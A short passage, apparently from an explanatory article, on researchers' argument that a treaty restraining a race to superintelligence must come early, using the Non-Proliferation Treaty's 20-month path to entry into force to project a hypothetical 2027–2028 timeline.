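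The researchers warn that their treaty has to come early. If a superpower believes that superintelligence is within reach, it may accept years of economic isolation to get there first. International treaties rarely move fast. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain all backed the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and it still took 20 months to enter into force after it opened for signature. At that speed, a treaty that countries began signing in January 2027 would take effect in September 2028.
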